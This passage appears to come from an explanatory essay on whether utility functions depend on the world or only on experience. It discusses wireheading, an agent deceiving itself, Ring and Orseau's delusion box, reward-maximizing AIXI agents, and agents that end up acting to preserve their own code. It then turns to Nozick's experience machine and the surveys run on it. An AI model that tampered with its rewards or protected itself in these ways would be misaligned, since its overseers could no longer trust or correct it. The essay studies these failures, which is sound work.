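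Silverstein argues from the same theory that, since all our desires have their source in happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself. This is much less convincing. He has already argued that our desires are unreliable guides to what is good for us, using the example of a world where everyone craves cigarettes for their own sake but doesn't enjoy them. It is unclear why the origin of our desires should be a better guide. The reasoning would also apply to pleasure itself. Animals presumably evolved the capacity for pleasure because it led them to act in ways that left more descendants. If the source of a desire shows what is good for us, we could go back one more step and conclude that leaving descendants is the only thing good for us in itself.

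## Scoring the future rather than your later belief about it

An agent who wants a stranger to live can still choose badly if she picks the plan that will leave her most convinced he lived. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) describes a programmer who accidentally builds this mistake into an artificial agent.

The programmer has a utility function U over states of the universe, and writes a routine that works out U from whatever the agent knows when the routine runs. The agent could use the routine to choose between plans in two ways:

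- predict what the routine will return after each plan, and choose the plan with the highest predicted result;
- predict what each plan will bring about, run the routine on those predictions now, and choose the plan with the highest score.

Suppose honest work would bring about a state worth 60. The agent could instead make itself believe that the universe is in a state worth 100, though the real state would be worth 0.

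| Plan | Utility of what really happens | What the routine will return afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive itself | 0 | 100 |
| Work honestly | 60 | 60 |

An agent that scores its later belief about the future deceives itself, while one that scores the future itself chooses to work. The two can disagree even if the deception is unreliable. If it succeeds with probability q, and the agent otherwise discovers that the state is worth 0, the first agent deceives itself whenever 100q is more than 60. The second never does, because the real state is worth 0 whether or not the agent is fooled.

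The first procedure works while the agent's beliefs stay accurate, because the two columns then agree. JGWeissman admits that we might have expected it to work, since the programmer built the agent to have accurate beliefs. But it can fail when a plan can change the beliefs, or change the routine so that it returns high values for whatever was going to happen anyway. Computer scientists call this *wireheading*, after rats that neglected eating to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

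In de Blanc's diagrams, the first procedure takes its number from the small box, which represents the agent's extrapolated future mind. Even if the routine in that box counts living humans, which is a world-based utility function, a false belief that billions of people were alive would satisfy the agent. The agent therefore needs a world-based function and also has to apply it to the futures it predicts, rather than to the beliefs it will hold in them.

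### Judging a change in your own utility function

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formalizes both procedures. A *hedonistic* agent evaluates future events with the utility function it will have when they happen. *Ignorant* and *realistic* agents use the utility function they have now, but an ignorant agent predicts the future as if it could not modify itself.

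Suppose an agent whose work is worth 60 could rewrite its utility function so that every future scores 100, after which it would stop working. The hedonistic agent gives this plan 100 and accepts it. The realistic agent predicts no work would get done and gives it 0. The ignorant agent assumes it would keep working, so it gives the plan 60 and might rewrite itself by accident.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent that judges changes by its present utility function will never replace that function. Such an agent already picks the best available action and the best available version of itself at every point. A replacement could do strictly better only by making some later choice that beat the best one, which is impossible. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that it changes only for a strict improvement, and that nothing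 in its environment can read or rewrite its program, though this last assumption may not hold for a real machine.

The one case in which an agent should use a later utility function is that of *value learners*, which Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. According to Hibbard, these agents have a pool of possible utility functions, and what they observe determines how probable each one is. *Value learners & wireheading* explains the idea with a drone that delivers sandwiches to a customer who is equally likely to want cheese or ham. The right sandwich is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 1. If the drone scores every delivery by its present equal mixture of the two utility functions, either sandwich is worth 5 whatever the customer says, and asking lowers the total to 4. If it scores the delivery by the utility function it will have after hearing the answer, asking first is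 worth 9.

The drone's probabilities determine in advance how each history of actions and observations should change its utility function, so this isn't the hedonistic agent's mistake, though it looks similar. Planting a false memory of a ham order wouldn't be evidence that the customer wants ham, because the history would include the planting.

### What is right in the objection from sense data

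A reader of *The Domain of Your Utility Function* made an objection that applies to both procedures. If we count an agent's awareness of its own internal state as a kind of perception, then the agent has access only to sense data, so its utility function can take only sense data as inputs. An agent with a world-based function would first have to reconstruct the world from its perceptions, so the world-based functions it can calculate are a subset of the perception-determined ones.

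Much of this is right. Let h be the agent's *observation record*, the full sequence of its actions and of what it perceived. For any utility function U, define a new function V that depends only on the record:

V(h) = E[U given h] = Σ P(f given h) × U(f)

where the sum is over all futures f. The expected value of V for any plan is then

Σ P(h given plan) × V(h)

= Σ Σ P(h given plan) × P(f given h) × U(f)

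= Σ P(f given plan) × U(f)

which is the expected utility of the plan according to U. The last step requires that once we know the record, knowing the plan tells us nothing more about the future. This is reasonable because a plan affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the record lists them all. The averages also have to exist.

We can check this with the woman who posts medicine to a stranger. Her world-based function gives 9 if she posts it and he lives, and −1 if she posts it and he dies. He lives with probability 0.8. Suppose, contrary to the original example, that half of the people who survive write to thank the sender. A letter then has probability 0.4, and a record with a letter has value 9. If no letter comes, the probability that he lived is 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3, so that record has value 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × (−1), or about 5.67.

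E[V given posting] = 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5.67 = 7

This is the same 7 as before. V gives equal scores to two futures in which no letter comes, even if the stranger lives in one and dies in the other. This can't affect her choice, because she could favour one of these futures only by acting differently, which would also change her record.

Another reader noticed the same thing about the diagrams. This reader wrote that the diagram in which utility comes from the small box loses no generality, because the agent could move its extrapolation of the future into the utility function.

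The woman can still care about more than her perceptions, because V combines what she wants with what she believes. If she had trusted the post less at the start, and thought he had a 0.5 chance of living, a record in which she posts the medicine and never expects to hear anything would be worth 4 to her instead of 7, even though she wanted the same things. A letter matters to her as evidence. She wouldn't pay someone to forge one, because her record would then include the payment, and a letter she had ordered wouldn't raise the chance that he lived. Using V leads to the same choices as JGWeissman's second procedure.

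The objection also doesn't rule out world-based functions. An agent can still calculate some of them, even if every one it can calculate is also a function of its record.

### The offer to kill and forget

The argument for V assumed that nothing disappears from the record. One of de Blanc's readers suggested a case in which something does, asking whether you would kill someone for $100 if a drug or hypnosis then made you forget it and you could never find out.

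Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 1 to receiving $100 and −1,000 to the victim's death. After the killing, the hypnotist makes the agent remember the money as a gift.

| Plan | Utility | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Kill, take $100 and forget | −999 | "Someone gave me $100" |
| Accept a real gift of $100 | 1 | "Someone gave me $100" |
| Refuse the offer to kill | 0 | "Nobody gave me $100" |

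A fixed function of the remaining record gives the first record, r, a single number, so it can't give −999 to the killing and 1 to the gift.

Averaging over everyone with this record doesn't help. If only one in a million of them got it by killing, E[U given r] = 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. An agent who scored plans by this number would accept the offer to kill, since refusing is worth 0. The derivation fails at its last step because the plan contains information about the victim that r does not.

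The agent can avoid this by scoring the full record h before he forgets, since h still lists the killing. But his utility then depends on an event that has left no trace in his later mind, so the sense data he will have by then are not enough to determine it.

Someone who counts only experiences could reply that the killer does experience the killing, even though he forgets it, and that those minutes count against the plan. But if he cares about pleasure and pain, those minutes count only as much as they hurt. The person making the offer could offer more until the reward outweighed the horror, or add a drug that made the killing feel like nothing.

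The reader who suggested the case expected a person whose utility function depends only on their perceptions to say yes. Another reader answered that almost nobody would *say* yes, because saying it would reveal something about them to the listener. The first reader then asked what people would do instead. He added that he usually stipulates that the killer faces no other consequences, because most of the reasons not to kill people are practical. Someone else distrusted the offer because covering up a murder should cost at least a few thousand dollars.

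### Agents that maximize a reward

Research on idealized artificial agents usually assumes that the record is complete. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model, sends its environment an action at each step and receives an observation, part of which is a numerical reward. It considers every program that would have produced the observations so far in response to its actions, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the main result that AIXI maximizes expected total reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. No computer can do this calculation exactly.

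AIXI's utility function depends only on its perceptions, which include its rewards. De Blanc made a similar assumption for his convergence theorem, and one of his readers remarked that people who use such functions are mostly trying to prove theorems and aren't confused about the alternatives. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, also uses such a function in one formula. It gives each observation x the utility log g(x), where g is a probability distribution that represents the agent's preferences, and adds these utilities up over time. An agent with this utility function would value a perfect forgery as much as the original, because both would produce the same observations.

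Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined an agent that can forge its own observations. They give it a *delusion box*, a device that can replace each observation before it reaches the agent. The agent writes the box's program as part of its action.

Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let r be the reward it expects on average without using one. Rewards run from 0 to 1. If the agent uses the box to send itself a constant reward of 1, it can expect at least P × 1. If it doesn't, it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. Using the box is better once

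P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.6, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 71 percent sure the box exists. These estimates favour honesty because they give the agent no reward if it tries to use a box that isn't there, and full reward for ordinary behaviour in every world without a box.

An agent with a goal does no better if its utility function defines the goal only in terms of observations. In Ring and Orseau's version, each step of delay halves the value of success. If three forged observations look like success and real success takes ten steps, the agent will cheat once P is above 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly will use the box to send itself predictable observations.

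The fourth agent Ring and Orseau consider aims to learn as much as possible about its environment. It doesn't use the box consistently, because it can't learn much about the world outside from a sequence it programmed itself. They conclude that this agent may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard replies that the agent's utility function is very specialized, and that we would want to give machines other aims.

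Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they didn't have rigorous proofs for all of them. A lemma in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) is simpler but assumes more, namely that an action producing the maximum observed reward is available in every state and that ordinary work always brings less. An agent that maximizes observed reward then always prefers that action. Those assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion, whereas the delusion box argument shows how an agent that is unsure whether it can tamper might still come to prefer tampering.

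Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. An agent with a reliable supply of perfect rewards then has little to gain from the outside world, but it can still lose the code that keeps the rewards coming. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-based agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

A utility function that depends on the record doesn't have to lead to any of this. The record includes the action that programmed the box, so V would assign no value to the forged rewards. The reward-based agent looks only at the reward. For this reason, Hibbard insists that a utility function must use the agent's actions as well as its observations.

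### Agents that score a model of the world

Hibbard got his alternative by thinking about his dogs. He can't see them as he writes, but he is confident they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. Their happiness is one of his motives. He judges it from a picture of the world he has inferred from his observations, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the picture wrong.

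His artificial agent works in two steps. It first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then calculates the utility of a record by averaging over the histories z that the environment might have had, according to the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z given h) × U(h, z)

This is V(h), with the agent's learned model supplying the probabilities.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, an agent tries to guess the next value of a switch, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the switch is certain to be right on three guesses out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average score is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The agent can also choose to see whatever it likes instead of the switch. If it scored each guess against what it saw, it could make itself see the value it had guessed and score 1 every time. Hibbard's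 agent scores each guess against the switch in its model. If it always replaced its view of the switch, it would lose track of the switch's value and average only 0.5.

In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match a variable it never observes but can work out from two others that it does observe. At each step there is a 1 percent chance of a disturbance that would spoil its calculations, so it needs to keep observing them. He proves that the agent won't tamper with its observations if it has already learned the right model. He argues, without a full proof, that it very probably will learn that model.

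These are examples, and Hibbard says he hasn't shown the same for a broad class of agents. He also points out that an agent that had perfectly learned a deterministic environment would no longer need to observe it. In general, a false belief harms an agent of this kind only if it leads to worse choices later. If the woman with the medicine had no more decisions to make, a pleasant delusion about the stranger wouldn't affect him. She might value the pleasure, but she wouldn't accept it in place of his survival.

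In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter extend AIXI to other utility functions, partly because of an argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it received. Their agent's utility can be any *continuous* function of its record, which means roughly that you can estimate the utility of an endless record as closely as you like from a long enough beginning. They prove that a best policy exists for every such function.

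Without continuity there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once and gets 1 − 1/t if it presses on step t. Waiting one more step always improves the prize, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions still apply to records, not directly to the world. This restricts an agent with a complete record less than it seems to, because V can stand in for a world-based function as long as V is continuous.

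Some of the programs that make up AIXI's beliefs stop making predictions after a while, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The agent therefore needs a way to score a record that breaks off. Suppose it can choose 1 or 2 at each step and gets that many points, but choosing 2 carries a 0.5 chance that the record ends before the points arrive. Points count for half on the first step, a quarter on the second and so on. Always choosing 1 is worth 1. Always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3 if the record ends because the agent dies and gets no more points. But Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the break may only reflect the agent's ignorance. If the agent then assumes the worst possible rewards from that point on, which here means 1 point per step, always choosing 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better plan.

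### Finding the stranger in a new model

An agent that cares about things in the world must be able to identify them in its model of the world. Hibbard's example is a utility function that gives 1 when "John Smith" is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designer can supply a name, a description and photographs, but these may match nothing in the model the agent learns, or several things. Hibbard thinks such a function can't be defined if the designer knows nothing about the environment. He adds that rewards don't solve this problem, because an environment that reliably signals what the agent should do is not an unknown environment.

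Bad models can also cause more ordinary harm. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Anyone who plans with a model could make this kind of mistake, however selfish they are. *Math for AI safety* reports a general theorem about the need for good models. Suppose an agent responds nearly as well as possible to every change in a large family, including changes that hide some of its observations. In almost all cases that meet the theorem's conditions, its behaviour then determines an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. An agent that cares only about its own experiences would therefore need a good model too, though perhaps of fewer things.

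Only world-based functions have the problem that a better model may no longer contain the things the agent cared about. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a model based on classical physics and asks it to keep a region at a certain temperature, which the programmer defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent can now predict more accurately, but its utility function no longer applies to what it predicts.

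De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, with a probability for each, and then use the old utilities. He looks for the translation under which each model most closely reproduces the other's predictions about observations and the results of each action.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search found several possible translations, and the best one from ten runs matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, which seems correct.

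If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the new middle square a utility of about 0.5. This is less obviously correct, because the agent may have wanted to be next to the left end, which would make the middle square worth nothing. We can't tell from the old model, because in a corridor of four squares the agent never had to distinguish "next to the end" from "a third of the way along".

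De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same senses and possible actions. The problem also exists outside this kind of model, for instance in Jeffrey's framework.

An agent like AIXI avoids the crisis because its possible perceptions stay the same however much its model of physics changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate its reward, which is only a proxy for those effects.

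The escape works for a reward that arrives as a number, but someone who cares about pleasure and pain still needs a model of her own mind. If scientists discovered that what she calls pleasure is several different processes that usually occur together, she would have to decide which of them she had wanted.

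## Testing whether you value anything beyond your experiences

An agent with an experience-only utility function is indifferent between the two futures in every matched pair. You can test your own utility function by imagining such a pair and asking which future you prefer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pair that the philosopher Shelly Kagan devised about a businessman. In one life, his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In the other, they only pretend to, for their own gain, and he never finds out. If you would rather live the first life, your utility function has an input that isn't one of your experiences.

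Choosing is itself an experience, which makes a matched pair harder to build. A woman who picks the deceived life knows, at least for a moment, that she has picked it, and the knowledge may hurt, making her two options feel slightly different. To avoid this, we can let someone else choose and ask her which result she hopes for.

It also helps to ask about particular cases. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) describes asking people whether an event can make their lives worse if they never experience any of its effects. They answered confidently, but often contradicted themselves when he asked about being insulted behind their backs and never finding out.

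### The two pills

A reader of *The Domain of Your Utility Function* proposed a test in which the future that feels better is worse in another way. Your best friend is dying, and you can have one of two pills. If he swallows Pill A, he recovers, but he gives off a pheromone that convinces you for the rest of your life that he died, and you never meet again. If you swallow Pill B, he dies, but you always believe that he recovered and is living on another planet, and you occasionally hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him.

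The reader assumed that you would choose Pill A and concluded that you want your friend to be healthy and don't merely want to believe it.

Pill A brings grief and Pill B brings comfort, so these futures aren't a matched pair. Choosing A shows that you don't rank futures by how pleasant they are for you. But an experience-only function can rank different experiences in any order, so someone who valued only their own experiences could still choose A if they valued the experience of grief more than comfort.

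To close this gap, suppose a third pill, Pill C, cures your friend, who then moves to another planet and calls you from time to time. Everything you experience is exactly as it would be with Pill B. If you would choose A over B, you would presumably also choose C over A, since your friend lives either way and C spares you the grief. By transitivity, you then prefer C to B. Unlike A and B, C and B are a matched pair, so your utility function is world-based.

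If a life of believing him dead scores 0, a life of believing him well scores 10, and his survival adds w, then Pill A is worth w, Pill B is worth 10 and Pill C is worth 10 + w. You choose A over B only if w is above 10, but you prefer C to B if w is above 0. So if you pick Pill B over Pill A, you may still care about your friend's survival, though less than about avoiding decades of grief.

The thought experiment needs few other assumptions. You might feel guilty in the minute before Pill B takes effect, but for someone who counts only pleasure and pain, that can't outweigh decades of grief. The thought experiment does have to assume that if you take Pill A, you have no hope that he survived, because hope would be a comfort.

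The hallucinations are a bigger problem. Another reader objected that if you can't tell them from the real person, they are as sapient as he is. If so, Pill B would create someone very like your friend for the length of each call, which would make a preference for Pill C harder to interpret. The simplest fix is to remove the conversations from both pills, leaving only the belief that he is well and too far away to call.

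### Nozick's two versions of the machine

Nozick described his experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and again in *The Examined Life* (1989). In the 1974 version, you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You plug in for life, but every two years you leave the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose your next two years of experiences. Inside, you think it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay outside to look after them. Nozick also tells readers to disregard a few moments of distress before plugging in.

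The 1989 version removes some distractions. You can program the rest of your life at once, so there are no breaks, and you won't remember entering. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and an optional random device can add uncertainty. Nozick says he is asking whether a life on the machine would be the best life possible, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

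Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and in 1974 he suggested some reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. He then imagined further machines to supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would give you whatever character you wanted, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. Each addition removes one possible reason for refusing. If you would still refuse, you must have some other reason, and Nozick guessed that we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

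In the 1989 text, Nozick also considers a machine that gives everyone you care about a coordinated part of the same illusion. He finds this less objectionable than a private illusion, but still objectionable.

The machine offers better experiences than ordinary life, so refusing it raises the same difficulty as choosing Pill A. Again we can add a third future, a real life in which you actually write the novel and have exactly the experiences the machine would provide. If you prefer that life to your present one, and your present one to the machine, then you prefer the real life to the machine life that feels the same.

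This extra question also helps us interpret a refusal to use the machine. A woman who would turn down the real life as a celebrated novelist may dislike upheaval, or find the thought of so much success exhausting. She could refuse the machine for the same reason, in which case we couldn't infer from her refusal whether she values reality.

You also have to suppose that the person in the tank is still you. According to the encyclopedia, Christopher Belshaw doubts this, because an ordinary man who suddenly rivalled Proust would find it odd unless the machine had greatly altered his mind. Someone who thinks plugging in amounts to dying could refuse even if he cared only about his own experiences.

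Nozick excluded other people's needs because he was asking what matters about a life apart from how it feels to the person living it. If you only want to know whether your utility function depends solely on your experiences, you can include those needs. Suppose a father stays out of the experience machine because his daughter needs him, even though he would be blissfully unaware of her once inside. His choice then depends on something other than his own experiences.

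### What people answer

In August 2012, Weijers surveyed students in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 percent) chose reality, and he found no statistically significant difference between the philosophy and marketing students. According to the encyclopedia, Hindriks and Douven (2018) got 71 percent with a shorter version. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* lists 1,642 philosophers' answers to the question from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Of these philosophers, 76.9 percent would not enter the machine, 13.3 percent would, and 9.8 percent gave another answer.

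We can't tell from the totals why people refuse. Weijers asked his students to explain their choices and judged that 34 percent of those who refused had ignored something the scenario stipulated, for example by worrying that the machine might not work properly. Nine percent said that coming out every two years would be depressing. They accepted the scenario, but someone who counted only her own experiences could give the same answer. Weijers classed 10 percent as victims of an overactive imagination because they called the machine scary or unnatural. This seems unfair, as the encyclopedia says, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

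About 22 of the 79 students ignored the stipulations. Of the other 57, 44 (77 percent) refused to plug in. If all 22 would have plugged in after reading more carefully, 44 of 79 (56 percent) would still have refused, which is a much smaller majority.

Philosophers do not seem to follow the instructions any better. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2019) tested the claim that their training protects them from such mistakes and found evidence against it. According to the encyclopedia, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality had failed to imagine the scenario as described, compared with 39 percent of the other participants who chose it. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the scenario. If 46 percent of the refusals in the PhilPapers Survey were unreliable for the same reason, about 680 would remain, still more than the 219 philosophers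 who would enter.

Some of these supposed failures are good evidence here. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," and another wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. The encyclopedia counts such answers as mistakes because the question was about the respondents' own well-being. The machine could give the first philosopher perfectly convincing experiences of a husband and son, so her answer suggests that she cares about the real ones, unless she only wants to avoid a few minutes of guilt before entering.

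Hindriks and Douven found that 53 percent of people would take an "experience pill", which makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive, while 29 percent would accept the machine. Someone who takes the pill keeps her real friends and still sees the real world, so taking it is consistent with wanting both. She does give up having feelings that suit her circumstances. Hindriks and Douven also tested a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, which is even further from Nozick's question.

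### Status quo bias

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. He put the question to three groups of 24 students. In the group told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 chose reality. In the group told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half did. He told the third group nothing about their real lives. In a further version, which added that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59 percent chose to stay in the machine.

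De Brigard attributes this to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People tend to stay where they think they already are, whether that is reality or a machine. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers also argued that this bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's offer. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as a possible cause, and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find their simulated experiences meaningful.

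The encyclopedia reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13 percent when De Brigard reversed the question, but it omits that this reality was a prison. Somebody could value reality highly and still not want to spend the rest of his life in a cell. The Monaco version is a better test, though we can't tell whether the half who chose to leave the machine wanted reality or Monaco.

Weijers tried to reduce the bias in stages. He first rewrote Nozick's scenario to remove distractions, then asked about a stranger called Boris instead of the reader. In the last version, Boris has already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, so neither option simply continues his life as before. Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that the share in favour of the machine rose by 16 percentage points at the first stage and by 12 at each of the others. In the last version,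 about 55 percent thought Boris should choose the machine.

But Boris has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone who values both pleasure and reality can still think this much extra pleasure is worth more. The same view would explain why so many more of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly argues that people answer these questions by calculating pay-offs and trade-offs. Rowland also objects that De Brigard's version doesn't remove status quo bias, because the bias there favours the machine.

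Let r be the value you put on living in reality and b the value of the extra pleasure in the machine. If nothing else affects your choice, you refuse the machine when r is greater than b. If you accept, we learn only that r is at most b, and r may still be well above 0. So the students could all have valued reality even if every one of them had sent Boris to the machine.

If the familiarity of your present life adds s to the value of staying as you are, you refuse Nozick's offer when r + s is greater than b. A refusal then doesn't show that r is above 0, because s alone could be greater than b. De Brigard is right about that, but his results don't show that r *is* 0. You would leave his machine for an equally pleasant reality only if r were greater than s, so someone who stays may still value reality, but a little less than the familiarity of her present life.

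Basil Smith (2011) offered another explanation for De Brigard's results. Anyone who leaves the machine loses every relationship they have ever known, and it may be rational to want to keep those relationships. Smith surveyed a more varied sample in two countries and emphasized that people who left the machine would have to start their lives over. In his survey, 71 percent chose to stay. The result doesn't show whether they wanted the experience of familiar company or had come to care about the people in the machine, whom they had always taken to be real.

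Weijers later tested the effect of relationships in an online survey of Americans. Of 140 respondents, 42 percent thought they should accept a place in a machine that offered improved versions of their favourite people. He told another group of 101 that their family, friends and dependents had all gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again. In this group, 68 percent would accept. Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. However, losing your family also makes life outside the machine lonelier, which would give someone who values only experiences a reason to go in. The comparison therefore can't separate caring about your family from enjoying their company.

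Smith objected more generally that someone filling in a survey can't adopt the state of mind of a person who really faces the choice. The encyclopedia replies that people may judge better when they are calm. That is plausible if we want to know what they prefer on reflection, but it gives us less reason to trust their predictions of what they would do with the tank open in front of them.

### Two lives that are equally happy

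To remove the trade-off, Rowland rewrote the story of Boris so that he would be equally happy in either life. Half of his best experiences have come from the machine and half from reality. Both of his possible new lives will be very different from the respondent's own, and he won't remember choosing. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Eight chose the machine, and seven of their explanations showed that they had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

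This is close to a matched pair, though two lives can be equally happy without containing the same experiences. The survey also gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good. According to the encyclopedia, this mistake "severely undermines" the study, and Stevenson makes a similar complaint about the earlier surveys. But Rowland had asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Most said reality matters in itself. He adds that indifferent people should have split about evenly between the boxes, which would mean there were few of them. This argument is weaker, because indifferent people who had to tick a box might all have ticked "real life".

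Weijers and Nicholls (2018) discuss a further difficulty, which they call the freebie problem. Suppose a woman is 95 percent sure that only pleasure is good for her. If two lives are equally pleasant but only one is real, she should still choose the real one, because reality might also be good for her and she loses no pleasure by choosing it. So her choice is poor evidence against hedonism about well-being.

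It is much better evidence about her preferences. Her utility function is world-based because she wants the real life *more*, even if only slightly and only because it might be better for her. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) suggest that people favour the real life in such pairs because it does some good in the world, which would also be a world-based reason.

The wording of the surveys limits their use here. Weijers and Rowland both asked what would be best for Boris to do "for himself". That question is about well-being, and respondents' answers needn't match what they want for their own futures, as the father who would die for his child illustrates. The PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers what they themselves would do, but its question was about entering an experience machine and didn't include a real life with the same experiences as the alternative.

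### When one preference is enough

Suppose you imagine a matched pair, f and g, and clearly prefer f. If a utility function represents your preferences, it gives f the higher number, so it is not experience-only. One such pair is enough, because an experience-only function gives both futures in every matched pair the same number.

Being indifferent between the two futures in a single pair proves much less, because you may not care whether critics secretly laugh at your paintings but care very much whether your friend is alive.

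If you picked the loyal family only because you had to pick something, you may have been breaking a tie rather than expressing a real preference. You can check by using Savage's small bonus, adding one very pleasant afternoon to the life in which everybody is pretending. If you still want the loyal family, you weren't breaking a tie. You can also measure how much their loyalty is worth to you by increasing the bonus until you can't decide.

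The test also requires you to believe its stipulations. People find it hard to accept that a deception will never be discovered, and a man who suspects that he would eventually notice his wife's coldness is comparing a happy life with an unhappy one. He can try a case in which discovery is impossible, such as whether his friend's ship sinks or reaches port an hour after his own death. He should also still prefer f whether he imagines f or g as his present life.

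A preference that passes these checks counts even if you learned it from past happiness, as Silverstein's theory suggests, because you would still be ranking two futures that you could never tell apart by experiencing them.

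## Finding out what other people's choices depend on

A man puts $20 in a collection box for a family whose house has burned down. He may want the family to have the money, or he may want the good feeling of giving it. He would give in either case, so watching him doesn't tell us which he wants.

Experimenters try to separate the two motives by changing one reward and keeping the other the same. If the man can get the good feeling without giving, or the family can get the money without him, whether he still gives should depend on which he wanted. A simpler method is to ask people which option they would choose and which would make them happier, and see whether the answers differ.

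### Choosing what you don't expect to make you happiest

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, distinguished several things that economists had called utility. *Decision utility*, the preference sense of the word, is what a person's choices reveal about her preferences. *Experienced utility*, which is close to Bentham's sense, is how good or bad she feels, added up moment by moment. *Predicted utility* is how good or bad she expects to feel.

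People's choices can fail to maximize their experienced utility even if they care only about their own experiences. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, students held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. When they had to repeat one trial, 22 of 32 chose the longer one, which contained more pain. They probably remembered it as less bad because it ended better. This is no evidence that they valued anything except their own comfort. To test psychological hedonism, we therefore have to compare people's choices with their predictions of what they will experience.

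*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) reports this comparison for 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 American adults surveyed by telephone, and 633 Cornell University students. One of its 13 scenarios offers two jobs. The first pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only about 6 hours of sleep. Respondents said which job they thought they would choose and which would give them a happier life as a whole. Other versions asked about satisfaction with life, or about feeling happy in a typical week.

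Choice and prediction agreed 83 percent of the time on average. When they disagreed, they usually did so in the same direction. Here are the disagreements among the students, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way:

| A or B | Would choose A, but expected to be happier with B | Would choose B, but expected to be happier with A |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | 1% | 23% |
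| Following a passion or a practical career | 3% | 35% |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 22% | 3% |
| A concert or a birthday | 7% | 15% |
| A lasting legacy or more income | 8% | 17% |
| An apple or an orange | 2% | 3% |

The choice of fruit was a check on the method. Little except enjoyment depends on whether you eat an apple or an orange, so the answers should almost always agree, and they did.

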